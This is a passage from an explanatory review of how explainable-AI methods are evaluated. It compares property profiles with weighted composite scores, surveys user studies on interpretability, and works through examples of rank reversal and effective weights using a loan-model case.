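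Nauta and colleagues keep correctness and coherence separate, and they illustrate why with an example from Ribeiro and colleagues. A classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct, but it scores badly on coherence because people expect the classifier to rely on the animal. Averaging the two scores would give the explanation a mediocre total, even though it reveals what is wrong with the classifier.

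An explanation can also agree with the model's outputs, which Nauta and colleagues count as a form of completeness, and still be incorrect because it gives the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's predictions, found that race mattered in that model and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

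Few researchers produced anything close to a full profile at the time. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. Some kind of measurement appeared in 58%, and tests with people in 22%. Most of the papers with measurements covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Of these, 73 measured only one, often coherence, on which the explanation that highlighted the snow would have scored poorly.

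Nauta and colleagues suggest presenting all the scores together in a radar chart, with one axis for each property, or as a set of consumer labels. They do not expect any method to do well on every property, since a complete explanation, for example, is unlikely to be compact. They accept any trade-off between the properties as long as the method's developers give good reasons for it.

### Where the effort has gone

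*Unifying VXAI*, published in its final form in January 2026, is a larger and more recent review, though it covers only measures that can be computed without human participants. Dembinsky and colleagues classify their 41 families of measures on three dimensions.

The first dimension is the property the measure is meant to capture. There are seven properties: parsimony (being concise), plausibility, coverage (having an explanation for every case), fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The second dimension is the type of explanation the measure suits, such as lists of feature contributions, examples, simple stand-in models or text. The last dimension, contextuality, is how far the measure depends on the model and data or interferes with them.

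| What the evaluator does | Families of measures |
|---|---|
| Examines the explanation and the input, without the model | 13 |
| Also observes the model's outputs or internal activity | 13 |
| Changes the inputs and observes what happens | 7 |
| Changes or retrains the model | 6 |
| Uses specially chosen data or models whose reasoning is known | 2 |

The table matters to a bank because the bank may be unable to use the more demanding measures. A bank that buys its loan model from a supplier can count the features in an explanation, but it probably cannot retrain the model. Every measure of continuity requires changing either the inputs or the model.

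Fidelity has received the most attention, with 18 families that measure it directly and three that measure it partly. Plausibility has 12, coverage and consistency have two each, and efficiency has one. Researchers have also concentrated on certain types of explanation. There are 25 families for lists of feature contributions, but the review found only two in use for explanations written in ordinary language.

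The publications are even more concentrated than the families. Three families account for about 45% of all references: comparing explanations with a known answer (119 references), changing the features an explanation ranks as important and observing the prediction (75), and measuring the explanation's size (51). Half of the families have five references or fewer, and eight have only one.

These numbers show where researchers have proposed measures, but not how often people use them or how good they are. Efficiency may need only one family because anyone can time a calculation. Fidelity has many measures partly because none is accepted. The numbers may also overstate the work on fidelity, since many comparisons with a known answer use explanations that people have written or marked up, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such comparisons tend to measure plausibility. If the known answer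 for a photograph is the outline of the husky, an explanation that correctly highlights the snow will fail.

The two reviews also disagree about what belongs in a profile. Dembinsky and colleagues combine correctness and completeness into fidelity because the two are hard to evaluate separately. They leave out controllability and composition, partly because measuring them requires users. They also leave out confidence, which they regard as extra information rather than a quality of the explanation. Leaving a property out of a profile has the same effect on a comparison as giving it a weight of zero, so separate scores still require judgement about what matters.

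### When a profile can rank two methods

A profile does prevent one kind of mistake, because it shows when an explanation fails on fidelity, which a total can hide. Suppose the bank sends every refused applicant the same one-word explanation, "income". The explanation is as short as possible, available for everyone, instant to produce and always the same. If the seven properties in *Unifying VXAI* each had a score from 0 to 1 and equal weights, this explanation could get full marks on parsimony, coverage, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Its total would be 5/7, or 0.71, even if it scored zero for fidelity and plausibility.

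A profile is harder to use when choosing between two serious candidates. In the table below, the bank has scored method A and two versions of method B out of 10. The scores are invented.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B, long version | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| B, short version | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Method A is better than the long version of B on faithfulness and brevity, and equal to it on stability. A therefore dominates the long version of B, meaning that it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. A weighted sum would put A first whatever positive weights the bank chose, so the bank can rank these two without choosing any.

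Neither A nor the short version of B dominates the other. A leads by 2 on faithfulness, B leads by 3 on brevity, and stability makes no difference because they tie. If the weights of faithfulness and brevity are *f* and *b*, a weighted sum puts A first only when

2f > 3b

For A to win, faithfulness therefore has to count for more than one and a half times as much as brevity. With equal weights, B wins by 7.33 to 7.00. With weights of 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.2 for each of the others, A wins by 7.4 to 6.8. The bank cannot work out which weights to use from the three scores alone.

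Adding more properties makes dominance rarer. Suppose there are no ties, each method is equally likely to be better on any property, and the properties are independent. The chance that one of two methods is better on all *n* properties is then 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 4 for three properties, 1 in 64 for seven and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. Real properties are not independent. Dominance will be more common than this if methods that do well on one property tend to do well on the others, and less common if improving one property usually worsens another, as with completeness and compactness.

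A strict order of priority could rank the methods without numerical weights. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a rough order of fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, and finally coverage and efficiency, though they say the right order depends on the setting. A bank that followed this order strictly would choose A over both versions of B. But it would also have to choose a method that scored 8.1 for faithfulness and 1 for brevity over one that scored 8.0 and 10, which few people would want. Using a strict order means judging that no gain in brevity can make up for even the smallest loss of faithfulness, which is a stronger judgement than choosing weights requires.

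### The case for an explicit weight

People who want a single number can reply that anyone who chooses a method has to weigh the properties anyway. If a bank manager studies the two profiles and picks the short version of B, the choice makes sense as a weighted sum only if brevity gets at least two-thirds the weight of faithfulness. The manager may never have stated that weighting or even thought about it. If the bank published its weights, a regulator or a refused applicant could see and dispute them. The bank would also have to apply the same weights to the next method it considered, which would make it harder to adjust them to favour a particular method.

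Supporters of profiles can answer that people need the scores behind a total to check it, as the errors in Atrey and colleagues' totals showed. A manager may also want to require a minimum score for faithfulness, which a weighted sum alone cannot enforce.

Another worry is that developers will design methods to get a high total. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure may stop being reliable once people optimise for it. They point out that some methods for producing counterfactuals already optimise the qualities researchers later use to evaluate them. But separate scores have this problem too.

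The argument for explicit weights is convincing when someone has to choose one method, because they still have to decide after looking at a profile. It is less convincing for a published ranking, where the people who set the weights won't be the ones using the methods. *Unifying VXAI* also finds no consensus on how to combine measures meaningfully into a total. The approaches it lists include weighted sums, harmonic means (averages that a low score pulls down sharply) and comparisons with random or perfect explanations.

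### What standards and laws ask for

A bank can't easily avoid the problem by using an official metric, because the main official texts concentrate on what explanations should achieve. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes approaches and methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different stakeholders, including industry, academia and policymakers. A bank that follows it still has to identify its own stakeholders and their objectives.

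The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The principles are voluntary and prescribe no metric. Like the profiles, they have separate requirements for understandability and accuracy.

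The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. People significantly affected by certain decisions based on such systems also have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act sets no method for scoring either requirement, although it does require providers to state their system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. It leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, which could in principle include a metric for explanations.

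## The case for measuring what people can do

The EU AI Act and similar texts call for explanations that people can understand, and the most direct way to check this is to test people. Some researchers go further and argue that a model is interpretable only to the extent that it helps people do something better, such as predict its decisions or catch its mistakes. On this view, the number of rules in a model is a useful proxy only if it predicts how well people perform.

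Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that researchers cannot set or measure interpretability directly. They can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of features, and measure what people then do. The paper concludes that interpretability "should be defined by user behavior", not by what appeals to the people who build models.

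*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, turns this idea into a formula:

Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If loan clerks can predict 60% of the bank model's decisions without an explanation and 75% with one, the explanation has a utility of 0.15. The measure subtracts the first score because clerks who know about lending will guess many of the decisions correctly anyway. The survey defines debugging utility the same way, using the share of the model's errors that people fix.

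The bank also has to compare the clerks' answers with the model's decisions, not with whether borrowers repaid. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a program that identifies birds, makes the same distinction. A participant may recognise the bird but fail to predict that the program will misidentify it.

### Three levels of evaluation

The table below sets out Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

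| Level | Participants | Task | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Specialists in the field | The real task or part of it | Loan officers use explanations to find wrongful refusals |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict decisions about invented applicants |
| Functionally-grounded | None | A calculation | A program counts the questions in the decision tree |

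At the first level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the method's explanations with ones written by people. At the second, they suggest two tests of understanding. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different output.

Most of the scores described so far belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the quantity being calculated. They also accept it for early-stage methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. For example, a bank could compare trees by counting their questions if earlier experiments had shown that people use shorter trees better.

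Simple counts remain common. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares methods for making random forests readable and treats fewer decisions as greater interpretability. Billa et al. limit the depth of decision trees so that people can simulate them. Shallow trees are probably easier to follow, but we need experiments to find out how many levels people can manage and whether following a tree helps them notice its errors.

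### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had help from a model that used either two or eight features, and saw either its formula or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. The models' rounded predictions for ordinary apartments were identical, so any differences between the four groups came from the presentation.

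The two-feature model was a short sum:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, those who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions best. The published test statistic implies that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', which is a large effect. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave almost the same result.

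The short formula did not make people better at using the model. On ordinary apartments, participants given the formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those given the eight-feature black box, although on average they would have done better by copying them.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see a formula corrected this price less than those who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, so seeing the formula hurt participants' corrections much less than it helped them predict the model.

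Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, and that people stuck too closely to their earlier guess of the model's prediction. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw a formula did no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, but there was no significant difference when participants got a warning that the apartment was unusual. The same formula can help or hinder people depending on what else they see and do, and a score calculated from the formula alone would not reflect this.

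These experiments tested only lay people, on one task and with one kind of model. Participants with the two-feature model could see six features it ignored, and may have thought the model too simple to trust.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked which features of a set of rules make it hard to use. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. Participants used rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict a recommendation, check whether one was correct, or decide whether that answer would change if the facts changed.

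The table shows how many seconds each addition to the rules added to the average response time.

| Addition to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines. New concepts had a clear effect in both settings, but length did in only one. The effect of repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lage and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used repetition as a measure of interpretability.

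Designers could use results like these, instead of their own judgement, to set the weights in a complexity score. The weights would reflect only speed, since none of the additions clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so any difficulty showed up as extra time.

Unexpectedly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. Suppose the bank defines "stable finances" as two years in the same job, no missed payments and debts under £5,000. If two rules use the name, there are five conditions, three in the definition and one in each rule. Spelling the concept out in both rules takes six. An index that gives better scores for fewer conditions, as Nauck's does, would score the version with the definition better, although people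 were slower with that kind of rule set.

### A complexity score that depends on the reader

Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, propose a score that needs no user studies but still takes account of what the reader knows. It draws on cognitive load theory, according to which people can keep only a few items in mind at once but can treat something they have learned well as a single item. The first step is to break an algorithm down into operations that the reader already knows. The load of each operation *n* is then

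CL(n) = conditions to keep in mind + operations that feed into it + 1

and the cognitive complexity of the algorithm is the sum over all its operations:

CC = Σ e^CL(n)

Lalor and Guo illustrate this with the total revenue from a list of products. A reader who knows only basic arithmetic must multiply each price by the quantity sold (a load of 1) and then add the results (a load of 2), so the score is e + e², or about 10.1. A reader who knows more mathematics can treat the calculation as one operation, the dot product, so the score is e, or about 2.7. Conditions such as "only products that cost more than $10" add 1 to the load of every operation.

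| Task | Basic arithmetic | More mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all products | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Only products over $10 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Only products over $10 with more than 100 sold | 74.7 | 20.1 |

Lalor and Guo's score for a model can differ between a bank's analysts and its customers, whereas Nauck's index is the same for every reader. Lalor and Guo also prove that their method applies to any algorithm, that a computer can carry it out, that it gives one score for each algorithm and group of readers, and that extra knowledge never raises the score. These properties are useful, but a score could have all of them without predicting how people perform.

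The exponential function is the main thing to test. In this example, it multiplies the complexity by 2.7 for each extra condition. Lalor and Guo chose it because they expect difficulty to grow faster than the number of items, and they say other functions with this property could be used instead. Researchers could give people the three revenue tasks and see whether their times or errors grow at roughly this rate. The results from Lage and colleagues cannot answer this question, because their analysis assumed that each addition increases the time by the same amount.

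Lalor and Guo see their score as a complement to user studies. They call it formative, meaning it measures something that determines interpretability, while a test of prediction is reflective because it measures a result of interpretability. But if the score measures a cause, people should do worse on algorithms with higher scores, and only a user study can show whether they do.

### Rule-based indices put to users

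The 2009 web poll in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* asked users about the most widely used indices in order to evaluate them. Opinions differed widely, but a careful comparison revealed some distinct user profiles. The researchers concluded that no single numerical index would be widely accepted, and called for an index that people could adapt to the problem and to their own criteria.

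That conclusion supports letting users set the weights, but the poll collected opinions about interpretability and did not test whether people could use the systems. Two respondents who disagreed about which system was more interpretable might have understood both equally well.

*Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025) examines the components of such indices. It presents FuzzIC, a tool that calculates several criteria from earlier research, and a user study of those criteria. Some captured characteristics that significantly improved interpretability in practical applications, while others mattered less than expected. This is a problem for any index that weights its components equally, because a component that makes little difference to users can still change the ranking. A designer with such results could drop the weak criteria or give them less weight.

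### Whether computed scores predict performance

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tests whether the faithfulness of an explanation affects understanding. Two hundred people learned to predict how a simulated AI sorted line graphs into two classes. The class depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip, and similar peaks and dips elsewhere made that stretch hard to find without help. The explanation highlighted part of the line, and the researchers controlled how much of the highlighting fell on the correct stretch. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

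| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right. Lowering the explanations' correctness from 100% to 70% clearly hurt performance, but lowering it further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. A faithfulness score may therefore predict understanding over only part of its range. Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right.

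Earlier studies compared real explanation methods on photographs. The same paper reports that one of these studies, by Colin and colleagues, found no clear link between faithfulness metrics and people's predictions. But people can often guess a program's output for a photograph just by looking at the photograph. The abstract graphs prevented such guessing and also made the task unlike most real ones. Every participant had an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether poor explanations misled people or merely failed to help.

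Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a more realistic test. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with or without an explanation. The explanations used eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a feature treated as unknown. None reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher than without an explanation, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit.

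Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then checked whether computed measures such as faithfulness and sparsity (how far an explanation concentrates on a few features) predicted how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt. None of the standard measures was positively associated with either, and sparser explanations went with lower confidence. This counts against using sparsity to predict how people will react. It is weaker evidence about performance, because accuracy hardly differed between the versions, which left little difference to predict.

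Combining several measures may not help either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared seven computed metrics, such as the number of features changed, with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets. Statistical models that combined more metrics predicted the ratings no better, and often did worse on explanations they had not been fitted to. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, but a good proxy for people's ratings ought to correlate strongly with them.

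### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

Confidence ratings can be as misleading as the trust and satisfaction ratings in the score tested at Bosch. Three of the eight versions in the fraud study raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60% but did not reliably improve accuracy. If a bank chose explanations by these ratings, its staff could become more confident while making the same mistakes.

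Ratings are sometimes informative. Lage and colleagues found that people preferred the rules they could use faster, though they warn that online workers may like quick tasks because these pay more per hour. In the experiment with line graphs, people's ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their success at predicting (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct. With less correct explanations, most of the correlations were close to zero. An applicant usually cannot tell whether an explanation is correct, so neither the applicant nor the bank would know whether the rating was informative.

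Supporters of human testing can answer that this is a reason to measure what people do instead of what they say. But people can do well on a test for the wrong reasons. Of the 23 people who did best with fully correct explanations of the line graphs, 12 described the right pattern afterwards, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have understood the pattern but been unable to put it into words. Others may have been like the clerk who predicts loan decisions from age when the model uses credit history.

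### The cost of testing people

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes that user studies require time, varied participants and ethical review. It proposes measuring a program's running time and memory use as proxies for how easily people can simulate it. Both are easy to measure on any program, but a computer's speed need not match a person's, as the dot product example suggests.

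Tests with lay people can be fairly cheap. At the rates they report, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid their 3,800 participants about $7,300 in total, and the 200 people who studied the line graphs received £600. These sums leave out platform fees and the researchers' time. Specialists are harder to recruit. In *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), three specialists evaluated a tool that shows several explanations side by side. They found it useful, but three people are too few to measure performance reliably. If a proxy has passed a test with people, other researchers can use it without repeating the whole experiment, at least for similar tasks and readers.

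Another way to save money is to replace the participants with language models, which read explanations of another model and predict its outputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that such simulators could often predict well without any explanation. The model being predicted had classified half of the test texts correctly, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched many of the model's errors too. Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly.

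Researchers can hide the class names to stop simulators from solving the task directly. But when Poché and colleagues did this, the highest-scoring "explanation" just revealed the hidden names and contained nothing about how the model worked. They recommend including a decoy like this in every such test, along with more cases in which the model is wrong. These precautions make the tests more informative, but showing that the simulators' scores match human performance would still require an experiment with people.

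### When the task or the reader changes

Results from one group of people may not apply to another. In the evaluation by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, the specialist without a background in explanation methods had more trouble relating the rules to the other explanations. How people use an explanation also matters. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people predicted an AI's answers about mushrooms. When they went through the features and their thresholds one by one, their accuracy was 63.2% without an explanation and 74.6% with one. When they made rough calculations, it rose only from 60.9% to 64.6%.

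Some findings carry over between settings. Lage and colleagues found 21 effects that were statistically significant for meals, medicines or both. Nineteen had the same direction in both settings, and the other two were unclear in one of them. This is encouraging, but the two settings used the same logical structure with different words, so they were more alike than, say, lending and medical diagnosis.

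Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest looking for such regularities systematically. Researchers would make a table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, record how well people perform in each cell, and use statistics to find the factors that make some tasks similar. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, since every cell needs its own experiment. Testing 10 methods on 20 tasks would take 200 experiments.

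Even for a single group of people, one design can be better for one task and worse for another. The apartment experiments suggest that a bank should show its staff the model's formula if they need to predict its decisions, but should be careful about showing it if they need to catch its mistakes. If they need to do both, the bank has to decide how much each ability matters. Suppose, roughly, that it weights and adds the effects in standard deviations, with a gain of 0.9 for prediction and a loss of 0.2 or 0.3 for catching mistakes. Showing the formula is then better unless catching mistakes counts for at least three times as much as prediction. That weight might be reasonable for a bank that loses far more from one missed error than from several wrong guesses about the model.

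## Do the weights change the ranking?

A bank that cares roughly as much about predicting its model's behaviour as about catching its mistakes can decide whether to show staff the formula without setting exact weights. The same reasoning applies to any composite score. Designers do little harm by relying on their own judgement if every sensible set of weights gives the same ranking. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which weights they choose, and someone has to justify that choice.

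Several designers publish enough figures for others to check whether the weights change the ranking. The calculations below use rounded figures from published tables, so the points at which a ranking changes are approximate.

### Different points for LIME and the decision tree

Lin and Chang's points put the small decision tree ahead of LIME, 9 to 7. Suppose a bank uses many kinds of model and so values methods that work on all of them. If it raises the points for "model-agnostic" from 2 to 4 and lowers those for "model-specific" from 2 to 1, LIME leads 9 to 8.

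The order can change even if no label earns more than the 3 points for a readable model, which Lin and Chang are sure deserves the most. If "model-agnostic" and "post hoc" earn 3 points each and "model-specific" earns 1, LIME again leads, 9 to 8.

Six labels with disputed weights affect this comparison, three for each method. If each can be worth 1, 2 or 3 points, there are 729 combinations. The tree wins in 561 of them (77%), LIME wins in 78 (11%) and they tie in 90 (12%). The original order is fairly robust, although counting combinations doesn't show how reasonable each one is. Labelling matters about as much as weighting. If a scorer also counts the tree's structure as "model internals", the tree gains 2 points and beats LIME by 10 to 9 under the bank's first set of weights.

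### Different weights for rule-based algorithms

In *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-Based Algorithms*, SIRUS comes first on all six regression datasets when predictivity, stability and simplicity each have a weight of one third. The table below shows the results for different simplicity weights, with the remaining weight split equally between predictivity and stability.

| Dataset | SIRUS leads when simplicity's weight is | Leader below that range | Leader above that range |
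|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0 to 0.37 | None | Covering Algorithm |
| Machine (computer performance) | 0.30 to 0.35 | NodeHarvest | Covering Algorithm |
| MPG (fuel consumption) | 0.03 to 0.41 | Regression tree | Covering Algorithm |
| Boston (house prices) | 0 to 0.52 | None | Covering Algorithm |
| Student (final grades) | Any value | None | None |
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 0.12 to 1 | Regression tree | None |

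On Student, no choice of weights changes the winner, because SIRUS is at least as good as every rival on all three components. On Machine, changing the weights by a few hundredths in either direction is enough to change the winner. The result on Ozone is only slightly less sensitive, since the Covering Algorithm overtakes SIRUS once the weight on simplicity exceeds 0.37.

Other researchers have used weights that would change these results. For example, model size makes up half of Murali Krishnan and Hougen's Enhanced Interpretability Score. If Margot and Luta had given simplicity a weight of 0.5, the Covering Algorithm would have come first on Ozone, Machine and MPG.

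Some of Margot and Luta's conclusions depend much less on the weights. RuleFit, which comes last on Ozone, would come first there only if predictivity had a weight of more than 0.84. They also tried making each weight inversely proportional to the variance of its component. They say the results were very similar but don't give the figures.

### Removing a competitor

A ranking can change even when the weights stay the same. On Machine, NodeHarvest scores 0.56 and the regression tree 0.52. Without the Covering Algorithm in the comparison, the regression tree would have scored about 0.66 and NodeHarvest about 0.60. Decision theorists call it rank reversal when adding or removing one option makes two others swap places.

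It happens because simplicity compares each algorithm with the simplest one in the set. Without the Covering Algorithm, the simplest is SIRUS, whose simplicity rises from 0.25 to 1. Everyone else's simplicity also becomes about four times as large:

- Regression tree: (0.79 + 0.63 + 0.56)/3 = 0.66
- NodeHarvest: (0.73 + 0.91 + 0.16)/3 = 0.60

For the remaining algorithms, this has the same effect on the order as quadrupling the weight of simplicity. The result is approximate because the published figures are averages over ten data splits, and the simplest algorithm may differ between splits.

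The Composite Interpretability score has the same weakness, because Atrey and colleagues divide each rating and parameter count by the highest value in the comparison. With BERT included, a neural network that uses word counts (0.82) ranks as more interpretable than logistic regression with Word2Vec (0.97). If BERT and the systems that use it are removed, the neural network has the most parameters and receives the full 0.4 for parameter count. The neural network system then scores 1.25 and the logistic regression system 0.99, which reverses their order.

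People who rank countries have studied this kind of problem for longer. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics into a single index, warns that comparing every country with the leader relies on an extreme value, which could be an unreliable outlier. A fixed reference point would prevent the reversal. Margot and Luta suggest using a survey to find the largest set of rules that people are willing to use, so that one algorithm could be scored on its own. They accept that their present score is meaningful only in a comparison.

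### Nominal and effective weights

Even with a fixed set of competitors, a component's weight in a formula can be a poor guide to how much it influences the result. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally, and so averages three scores for each member of staff.

Suppose the three scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1.6% for the last two, but the correct figure is one ninth.) Even if the dean rescaled the scores to have equal variances, correlations could still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation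 with the average is 0.66 for each of them and only 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching matters almost three times as much as research.

Psychologists in the 1960s introduced a measure of this influence called the effective weight. For a component *x* with a nominal weight *w* in a total score *y*, it is

effective weight = cov(wx, y) / var(y)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and var is the variance. The effective weights of all the components add up to 1. Applied to the five algorithms on Ozone, the formula gives the following results.

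| Component | Lowest and highest value | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | 0.55 to 0.74 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Stability | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Simplicity | 0.01 to 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Stability has the most influence because the algorithms differ so much on it. Predictivity has a negative effective weight because algorithms that predicted better tended to get lower totals, even though the formula adds points for predicting well. This is largely due to RuleFit, which does best on predictivity and worst on the other two components. With only five algorithms, one unusual result can have a large effect.

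Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure the share of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed. This share is never negative, and when the relationship is a straight line, it equals the squared correlation. For predictivity on Ozone it would be 0.72, which correctly shows a close relationship with the total but doesn't show that the direction of the relationship is opposite to what a reader would expect.

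A study of six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, found that the nominal weights of components hardly ever matched their actual influence. In many cases, because the components were correlated, no set of non-negative weights could have achieved the designers' stated priorities.

A low effective weight is not always a fault. The OECD handbook explains that the weights in a sum are rates of exchange between components, not measures of their importance. If the bank's candidate models all predict about equally well, predictivity should have little effect on the choice between them, however much the bank values it. Low influence becomes a problem when designers present the weights as measures of importance, because readers will then expect a component weighted at 40% to have about 40% of the influence.

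### One parameter count dwarfs the rest

The Composite Interpretability score is an extreme case, because parameter count has a nominal weight of 0.4 but noticeably affects only BERT's score. Its effective weight is about 0.50 across all six models but about 0.0004 without BERT, so the six-model figure is misleading on its own.

Any positive weights would rank the six models in the same order, because VADER is at least as good as logistic regression on every component, logistic regression is better than naive Bayes on every component, and so on down to BERT. This is the ideal case for a designer, but it also means that the ranking didn't need a composite score.

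The weights start to matter when Atrey and colleagues add values for the methods that turn words into numbers. The OECD handbook recommends transforming components in which a few values are far larger than the rest, and taking logarithms is a common way to do this. If the score used the logarithm of the number of parameters plus one (VADER has none), the neural network would get 0.23 for its parameters instead of almost nothing. The neural network with word counts would then score 1.03, and logistic regression with Word2Vec would score 0.99. The two systems would swap places, as they do in the comparison without BERT, but this time because of a routine choice about how to rescale one component.

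### Equal weights are still weights

Designers who have no evidence for particular weights often make them all equal, as Margot and Luta did. The OECD handbook says most composite indicators use equal weights, but that this is still a judgement and can hide a lack of evidence. Equal weights can also favour one topic over others. Two of Murali Krishnan and Hougen's four components describe the size of a model, so size gets half the total weight.

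The handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements", however people choose them. According to the handbook, composite scores can still have value if designers are open about the whole process and test it. Its suggested tests include dropping components, allowing for errors in the data, and trying other weights and other ways of rescaling and combining the components. Designers could then report a range of plausible ranks for each country. Matejová and Paralič's sensitivity tests covered only part of this list.

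A stronger defence of equal weights comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how university staff would rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The predictors were each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college.

| Method of prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
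|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.48 |
| Weights fitted to data, then tested on other students | 0.38 |
| Judgement of the admissions committee | 0.19 |

The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but Dawes cites many other studies in which simple formulas did better than experts. Equal weights can beat fitted weights because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimates that fitting weights becomes worthwhile only with 15 or 20 observations per predictor.

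This looks like good news for interpretability scores, since it suggests that choosing sensible components matters more than weighting them precisely. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical combination of the features they had recorded did.

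But the argument depends on conditions that interpretability scores may not meet. The components have to predict the outcome well, and a higher value of each has to go with a better outcome whatever the values of the others. Having fewer conditions in a set of rules should then always help readers, but it did not always help in Lage and colleagues' experiments. Even the direction of an effect can depend on which outcome is measured, as it did when people saw the formula for apartment prices.

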